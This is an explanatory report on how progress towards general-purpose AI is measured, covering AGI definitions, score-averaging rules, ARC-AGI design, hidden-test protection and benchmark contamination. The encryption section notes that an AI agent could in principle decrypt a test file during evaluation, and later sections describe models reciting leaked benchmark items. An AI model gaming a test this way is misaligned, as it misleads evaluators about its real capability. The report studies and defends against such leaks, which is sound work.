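# Measuring how close AI developers are to general-purpose capability

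## What would it mean for a developer to be close to general-purpose capability?

General-purpose capability is the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. Most people mean a system with this ability when they speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI has built its stated mission around AGI since 2018, and Google DeepMind publishes research on how to measure progress towards it. Governments and investors would like to know how close each company is. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a researchers' association, reviews proposed tests from Alan Turing's imitation game to the newest benchmarks and finds none that the field generally accepts.

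A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which a company adjusts during training until the program turns inputs, such as a question or a picture, into useful outputs. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are models, and OpenAI, which trained them, is their developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do, so careful testers give people the same tasks. Those people's measured performance is the human baseline.

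Testing a developer's released models can understate how capable the developer is. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, at about the same time, disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote about it. According to OpenAI, a more capable model that it had kept in-house produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it, so judging the company by Astra alone would have underestimated its progress.

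The alternative is to look at a developer's computing power, money and staff. These input indicators help show what the developer could train next, and outsiders can often estimate them without access to any model, but they cannot show whether the spending produced a better model. Both approaches also need an endpoint to measure closeness against, and researchers have defined that endpoint quite differently.

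### Where researchers put the endpoint

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to their co-author Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, who suggested it as a book title in 2001. Google DeepMind had tried to define the term in 2023 with Levels of AGI, a framework that rates systems on how well they perform and how broad a range of tasks they cover. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework's creators placed the language models of the time at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", and judged that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that fits most older ideas of the term. Burnell and colleagues concede that the framework left open how to tell how far a system is from AGI.

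One proposal is to test AI systems on ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these at once. Testers would run the system on many tasks aimed at each faculty, keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have been trained on them, and have a third party audit the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms.

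The result is a profile across ten faculties, with no overall score. In the view of Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the median adult on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the adults in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost all of them.

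The median bar applies to each faculty separately, which makes it stricter than it looks. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one adult in a thousand (1 in 2^10, or 1,024) would beat the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but almost certainly well below half. A system could therefore miss the bar and still be as capable overall as many people. The procedure is also still mostly a plan. The paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, and the team found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

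It also matters which people an AI is compared with. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes definitions that require an AI to do anything a human can do on a computer. Einstein was a human, so such a definition requires genius even though it seems to require only ordinary ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) produces a single number. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Each of ten domains is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance,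 has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people think), and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 scored seven in this domain, losing two points for induction and the one for adaptation.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
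| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand, and two graders may well reach different totals. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both older than Astra.

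Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the 43 points GPT-5 lacks can't be converted directly into years, because some are harder to gain than others. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps in vision, hearing and speed. Long-term memory storage is harder. The models they tested stop learning when training ends and start afresh with each session, and they think fixing this needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, put the chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

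ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, uses a different endpoint, a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human can. The idea goes back to the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns rather than how skilled it becomes. On that view, a program that plays master-level chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after fifty. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, though its score was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize warns that even a full score would not prove that a system is AGI.

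So Astra looks close to the goal by one measure, but the AGI Society notes that other proposed measures have not been tried on it directly. In a related check, Aguilera Briones tested the common claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim, not those based on psychometric profile or learning efficiency. He did all the scoring himself, and his evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are dated, but the disagreement between definitions is still useful.

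### What the averaging rule does

After choosing the domains, an evaluator still has to decide how to combine their scores. Suppose a hypothetical system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 810/10 = 81%, which puts it 19 points from the goal. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The minimum, which is the worst score, is also 0%, so both of these methods put the system 100 points from the goal.

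Now let the developer work on the weak domain and leave the other nine at 90%:

| Weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 50% |

The first ten points of improvement in a developer's weakest area add one point to the arithmetic mean and 72 to the geometric mean. The choice of mean therefore determines whether fixing a crippling weakness counts as slight progress or as nearly reaching general-purpose capability.

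Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean on these grounds. It lets strength in one domain pay for failure in another, whereas in people poor working memory holds back reasoning too. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p approaches −∞, M_p approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an arithmetic mean he puts at 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

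The stricter numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. The invented system above has a geometric mean of 23% with this floor, but would have 57% with a floor of 1%. GPT-5's geometric mean in his results is 16% with the floor and zero without it. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark, but percentages on unrelated tests aren't on a common scale, so this is weak support.

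Weights raise a similar problem. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest, the invented system's arithmetic mean would drop from 81% to 72%. Equal weights are also a choice, because they depend on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten domains, while Burnell and colleagues give it one and treat learning as a separate faculty. Counting every question equally is no more neutral. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average therefore counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is the better sign of general intelligence.

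Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, chosen to favour breadth, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They advise publishing the profile along with the total. Khoja's 95% threshold also guards against weak domains better than the plain score does, since no system can average above 95% with any domain at 50% or lower. But deciding from a profile whether a system has general-purpose capability still requires a rule, and "above the median on all ten faculties" is the minimum rule applied to percentiles.

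### Human tests as a template

The objection from Sühr and colleagues goes deeper than weights. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, they write, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and its scores carry their usual meaning only there. In the standard model, a person's answer to item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

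where ξ is the hidden trait, λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on that trait, α_i is the item's own baseline and ε_i is noise. Measurement invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores from a person and a language model need not reflect the same ability.

GPT-4's results are a reason to take this worry seriously. It earned full marks for working memory in text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very strange combination in a human. A person has to hold a long string of digits in mind to repeat it, but a language model has the string in its input the whole time.

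*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) offers direct evidence from a neighbouring area. It examines human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and finds that in their original form they may not apply to language models, because a model can look unprejudiced on the test and still behave with bias. However, these tests measure attitudes, which a model can profess without acting on them. A model can hardly fake a correct answer in calculus unless it has seen the answer before.

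Defenders of the human template have partial replies. Burnell and colleagues restrict their claims to what a system accomplishes, not how, and accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on any given dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient, and want evaluators to rephrase questions and try similar ones. Neither reply establishes measurement invariance, which matters little if the score is only a record of which tasks a system can do, but matters a lot if it is used to predict performance on untested tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that they are looking for the underlying abilities that humans have. Olawale Salaudeen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology co-wrote both their paper and the critique by Sühr and colleagues, so the two groups may disagree less than the titles suggest.

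### What the companies mean by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's framework tests cognition rather than work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a far higher standard than the median adult's ability.

For some years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on one of these definitions. Under the companies' agreement, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, was to lose those rights once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces changes in the wording. Press reports in December 2024 revealed that the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject tests based on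 profit because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, The Decoder criticized the companies for not publishing a definition, criteria or the panel members' names.

Under the current agreement, which dates from 27 April 2026, Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. On the published terms, nothing in the agreement depends on whether AGI has been reached, so nobody determines that under it any more.

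*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press report on the launch of Astra in September, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". He said the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, then declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

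## How does a held-out task suite work, and what keeps it held out?

A held-out task is one that a model cannot have seen in training, so it has to work out the answer. The same task can be held out for one model and not for another. By March 2026, ARC Prize had published 25 of the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. They were new to older models, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used them to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after the games became public. Some scores came close to the maximum. The researchers had removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers but warn that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

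The ARC-AGI series is a good example because ARC Prize has documented three versions and changed the design each time in response to faults in the previous one.

### Writing the tasks

François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be that objects fall. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no language or specialised knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

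ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in a task. In one example, the test-taker must crop the grid to a frame, resize some coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version was too easy to solve by brute force. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs.

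ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI takes, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can reason for as long as it likes between them. Later levels have more weight, because the first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck.

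ARC Prize set up its own game studio to write the games for ARC-AGI-3. The designers had to avoid copying existing video games or repeating themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. The studio also ran up to a million random moves to check that nobody could complete the levels after the tutorial by chance.

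### Calibrating them on people

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that only two people tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people and used the results to balance the public, semi-private and private sets, so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between them. If the sets are equally hard, a system that does far better on the public set has probably been fitted to it.

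About 500 members of the public set the baseline for version 3. (The paper gives 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458.) They came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and earned about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and kept 135. A game qualified only if at least two of roughly ten people finished every level.

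Each of the five hundred people tried only about nine games, so the baseline for any one game comes from around ten people. For the hardest levels it comes from even fewer, because ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among only the players who completed the level.

Adding up ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games gives 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means that somebody could solve each game, not that a typical player could. The same gap exists in version 2, where *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong post, estimates that people on average solved 53% or less of the semi-private tasks.

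This affects how to read GPT-6 Astra's lead over people on version 3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median *successful* player, a higher bar than the median person. ARC Prize originally set the bar even higher, at the second-best player on each level, but found that a single lucky run could then define the baseline.

### Splitting the tasks and running the models

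| Version | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

The public tasks show people the format. In the first two versions they also served as training material.

The semi-private set exists because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to a closed model's developer in order to test the model. The developer keeps a closed model on its own servers, and outsiders send it questions through an interface called an API.

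ARC Prize reserves the fully private set mainly for its annual competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants submit a complete program, which runs without internet access, so the tasks never reach an outside server. ARC Prize points out that the lack of internet access also rules out systems such as GPT and Claude. The models people most want to measure, the leading closed ones, therefore can't be tested on the best-protected tasks.

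They do give a good measure of what open models can do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to fit on four modest graphics processors, and scoring 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private leaderboard. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%.

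Version 3 also changes how the sets relate to each other. In the earlier versions, the private tasks closely resembled the public ones. This left them open to benchmark-targeted training, in which a developer generates huge numbers of similar tasks and trains on them. Keeping the private tasks secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer never needs to see them. ARC Prize believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is suggestive. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain integers with no mention of ARC, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

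So the private games in version 3 rely mostly on mechanics that the public games lack. This makes a gap between public and private scores harder to interpret. ARC Prize's own documents also conflict on which set is harder. The paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, for people and AI alike. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set.

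The last step is to publish the scores without the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes that ARC Prize releases game-by-game results only for the 25 public games and gives aggregate scores for the other 110. Outsiders can't tell which hidden games a model failed, or whether one of those games was faulty. An academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods, but not each result.

### Ways of keeping items unseen

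Testing a closed model means sending the tasks to its provider, so keeping them secret depends on the provider's promise not to store them. ARC Prize requires providers to make this promise, called zero data retention. It accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, and plans to replace the benchmark roughly once a year. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027.

These agreements can affect a model's score and whether it is tested at all. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the same system scored 76.11% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. Land attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's no-retention mode, which prevented the model from calling tools. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. ARC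 Prize later reported a score for Fable 5.2.

Hidden tasks can also leak through scores. If an entrant changes one part of a program, resubmits it and sees the score rise, they have learned something about tasks they never saw. The four main ARC-AGI-1 competitions, held between 2020 and 2024, all used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the competitions produced about 10,000 scores. The 2026 competitions drew 98,208 entries. Kaggle usually guards against this kind of leak by showing scores on one set of tasks during a contest and deciding the final ranking on another.

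**Marker strings**, often called canaries, are long random codes that test makers put in every file of a benchmark. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from 2022, uses one. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included it, though the source might have been a page about canaries rather than the test itself. The method works only if developers do the filtering, and it misses any copy that lost the code, such as a screenshot or a forum post that quotes only the question.

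**Encryption** keeps the programs that collect web pages for training from reading the questions. Anyone who wants to run the test needs the key, so test makers often publish it near the encrypted file. If one person decrypts the questions and posts them online, those programs can collect them. An AI agent that can browse the web and run code could, in principle, decrypt the file during the test.

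*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version, in which test makers publish numbers computed from the questions instead of the questions themselves. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every piece of text. The model can start its answer from these lists and one further list without going back to the words, whereas ordinary training needs the words. Test makers could also translate the numbers for use in other models.

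This has a serious problem, because in a standard model the first layer's values for a piece of text depend only on that piece and, in some designs, its position. Anyone with the model could recover the question by computing the values for its whole vocabulary and looking up the matches. Test makers would have to disguise those values somehow. They would also need closed developers to feed the values into their own models.

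**Using items newer than the training data** takes less trust. A test maker can collect problems from this month's competitions and give them to a model whose training ended last spring. But outsiders usually have only the developer's word for when training ended, and a new problem can be an old one with different numbers. A model with web access may also find the answer online. The items need replacing as soon as developers train the next model. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that constantly replacing items is a lot of work and makes scores hard to compare over time.

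Anyone with the expertise can **write tasks privately**. The Chinese technology company ByteDance worked with specialists to build the 134 tasks in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), which average 57.2 hours of recorded expert effort each. It released 51 and kept 83 back. During a test, the AI works in one isolated environment and submits its work to another, which holds the grading material, so it can't read the answers off the disk. The 83 unreleased tasks are hidden from ByteDance's competitors, but ByteDance also trains its own models, and nothing technical stops it from using the tasks in that training. All five models in the study came from other companies.

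### Who can see FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over access to a private test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems from scratch, and a computer can check the answers. At the time, leading models solved about 2% of the problems.

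OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch didn't say so at launch. It disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. In January 2025, Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted it should have pushed for more openness.

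According to Epoch, OpenAI owned the 300 core problems, had the questions and solutions for most of them, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. For a separate holdout of about 50 problems, OpenAI was to get the questions but not the solutions.

The holdout was a way to check OpenAI's results without relying on the verbal agreement. If a model had learned the solutions, it should do noticeably better on the 250 or so problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. But a company with the questions could get around this check by hiring mathematicians to solve them. The check also can't rule out subtler advantages, such as using the problems to choose between versions of a model, which might raise scores on both sets.

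FrontierMath was still in use in early 2026. By then Epoch had added a harder tier, again with some solutions withheld from OpenAI, and a companion set of problems that no mathematician had solved.

### How much fifty items can show

A small holdout also has a statistical problem. Suppose a model answers 15 of 50 problems correctly, a score of 30%. If the problems are a random sample of all those the authors might have written, the standard error is

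√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 13 points. The model's real success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

Detecting a leak is even harder, because it requires comparing two scores that both have sampling error. With 250 problems in one group, 50 in the other, and a success rate near 30%, the scores have to differ by about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If access to the solutions raised a model's score by ten points, a single comparison would miss the effect about 70% of the time.

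ARC Prize's policy for outside submissions to ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite problem. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. Each set has 120 tasks, so a system with a true success rate of 75% on both would get scores more than three points apart about 60% of the time by chance alone. Land's gap of 3.2 points is therefore not evidence of overfitting. The 60% estimate treats the tasks as random draws. Matching the sets on human difficulty may help a little, but the rule would still reject many honest entries.

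Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, so reducing it from 13 points to 5 would take about 320 tasks instead of 50. Comparing two models takes fewer tasks if evaluators give both models the same ones and look at where the results differ. Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but ARC Prize uses a single run per score, partly because the runs are expensive.

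### Questions nobody can answer yet

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers don't exist yet, such as who will win an upcoming election. The model can't have memorised the answer, and its developer can't know it either.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI forecasters with professionals on such questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means giving about 22% more probability to what actually happened, and a 0.26-point lead means giving about 0.3% more.

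This is strong evidence of progress on a test that is very hard to leak, but it has some limits. The questions change every season, so some of the change in results could come from easier or harder questions. The bots can read the news and may find other people's forecasts there, which is fair in forecasting but makes it less clear how much of the reasoning is their own. The results also take months to arrive, and developers may have released better models by then.

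Unsolved mathematics problems have a similar appeal, and a proof can be checked as soon as it is written. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude's training data could not have contained a proof because nobody had found one before.

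It is a remarkable result, but it doesn't provide a success rate. Calculating one requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and companies mostly announce successes. A developer that publicises six solved problems might have tried 12 and solved half of them, or tried 600 and solved 1%. The publicised problems also aren't a random sample, since people may pick the ones where the AI already seems to be making progress. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof shows what the two could do together rather than how often Claude would succeed alone.

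A fairer test would fix the list of problems in advance, set the same budget and rules on human help for each, and publish the failures too. Epoch's set of unsolved problems fixes the list in advance. Each problem can be used only once, though, because a published solution can end up in the next model's training data.

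## How do leaked tests distort scores and rankings?

A test has leaked when its questions, answers or grading rules end up in a model's training data, or in something the model can look up while it takes the test. This is usually called contamination. Part of the score then comes from recall, which can make a developer look further ahead than it is. Developers can also raise a score without a leak, by training on material that resembles the test, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

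Leaks can happen at several points because developers train models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts.

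### Test items in pre-training data

The most direct check for leaks is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers rarely publish that data, and searches for exact text miss paraphrases and translations, as Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale*. Most detection methods therefore look for traces of the questions in the model.

A model that predicts a test's exact wording unusually well may have seen the test in training, but some questions are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Testers can also give the model the first half of a question and check whether it writes the second half, though the first half often limits what the second could be. Another method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically favor the published order,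 so this method has a known rate of false alarms, but it can't detect a copy that somebody shuffled. Post-training can make all of these signs less clear.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found evidence of leaks that is harder to explain in other ways. They tested base models from four Chinese companies on 20 well-known benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples followed by one test question, as in an ordinary test of a base model, but let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input.

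An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, all in one piece. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, is the clearest example of a leaked test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference solution. It also reproduced the original's typo "examble". Over the whole probe, the model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval.

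| Share of test items reproduced | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
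| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A long verbatim match is close to proof that the text was in the training data. The exception is WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that has read one sentence in a pair can produce the other without having seen it in training. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but Qin and colleagues don't treat those matches as evidence of a leak.

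Even an exact match doesn't show how the test got into the training data. ERNIE reproduced problems in the order of the test file, which suggests that its training data contained a full copy rather than scattered quotations. But copies of old benchmarks are common on the web, so we can't tell from the output whether Baidu included one on purpose.

A result of zero doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated either. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but more thorough checks and, in some cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions but only 6.1% of its complete items, so the strict rule rates the test as almost clean even though the model has plainly memorized the questions. The probe may also miss a test whose questions were scattered across the training data, because the model would not have learned to generate them one after another.

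The method works best on base models, and the leading closed developers don't release theirs. The strongest evidence of leaks is therefore about models well behind the frontier. OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and reported that frontier models can recall answers too. Outsiders have fewer ways to measure recall in those models.

### What zero credit does to a ranking

To see how much the leaks mattered, Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. They kept the number of items the same and averaged over the 20 benchmarks.

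| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is a striking result, but it depends heavily on the zero-credit rule, which assumes that a model would have failed every question it had seen. If L is the share of items that leaked and a is the model's accuracy on the others, then

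zero-credit score = (1 − L) × a

The zero-credit score counts every leaked problem as a failure. Because 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked, the highest possible score was 3.66%. ERNIE reached it by solving all six problems that hadn't visibly leaked. The score is deliberately cautious and shouldn't be taken as the model's real ability.

Dividing the zero-credit score by (1 − L) gives the accuracy on unleaked items alone. For ERNIE's four most affected benchmarks, the results are:

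| Benchmark | All items | Leaked items marked wrong | Unleaked items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

The effect is clearest on GPQA-Main, where ERNIE got 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored 48% to 51% on the whole test, so the leak probably added about nine points to ERNIE's score and turned an ordinary result into a clear lead. On OpenBookQA, the leak made almost no difference, since ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it hadn't recited.

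Doing the same for all 20 benchmarks leaves ERNIE in first place, with an average of about 84, compared with about 80 for MiMo and Hy3 and 78 for DeepSeek. ERNIE also has the highest score on MATH-500, where the probe found no complete matches for any model.

The 84 is too high, though, because the "unleaked" items include leaked items that the probe missed, such as most of HumanEval+. The 68.55 isn't a strict minimum either, since ERNIE's zero-credit average drops to 60.93 if reproducing the question alone counts as a leak. The evidence is enough to distrust ERNIE's published lead, but not to establish that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

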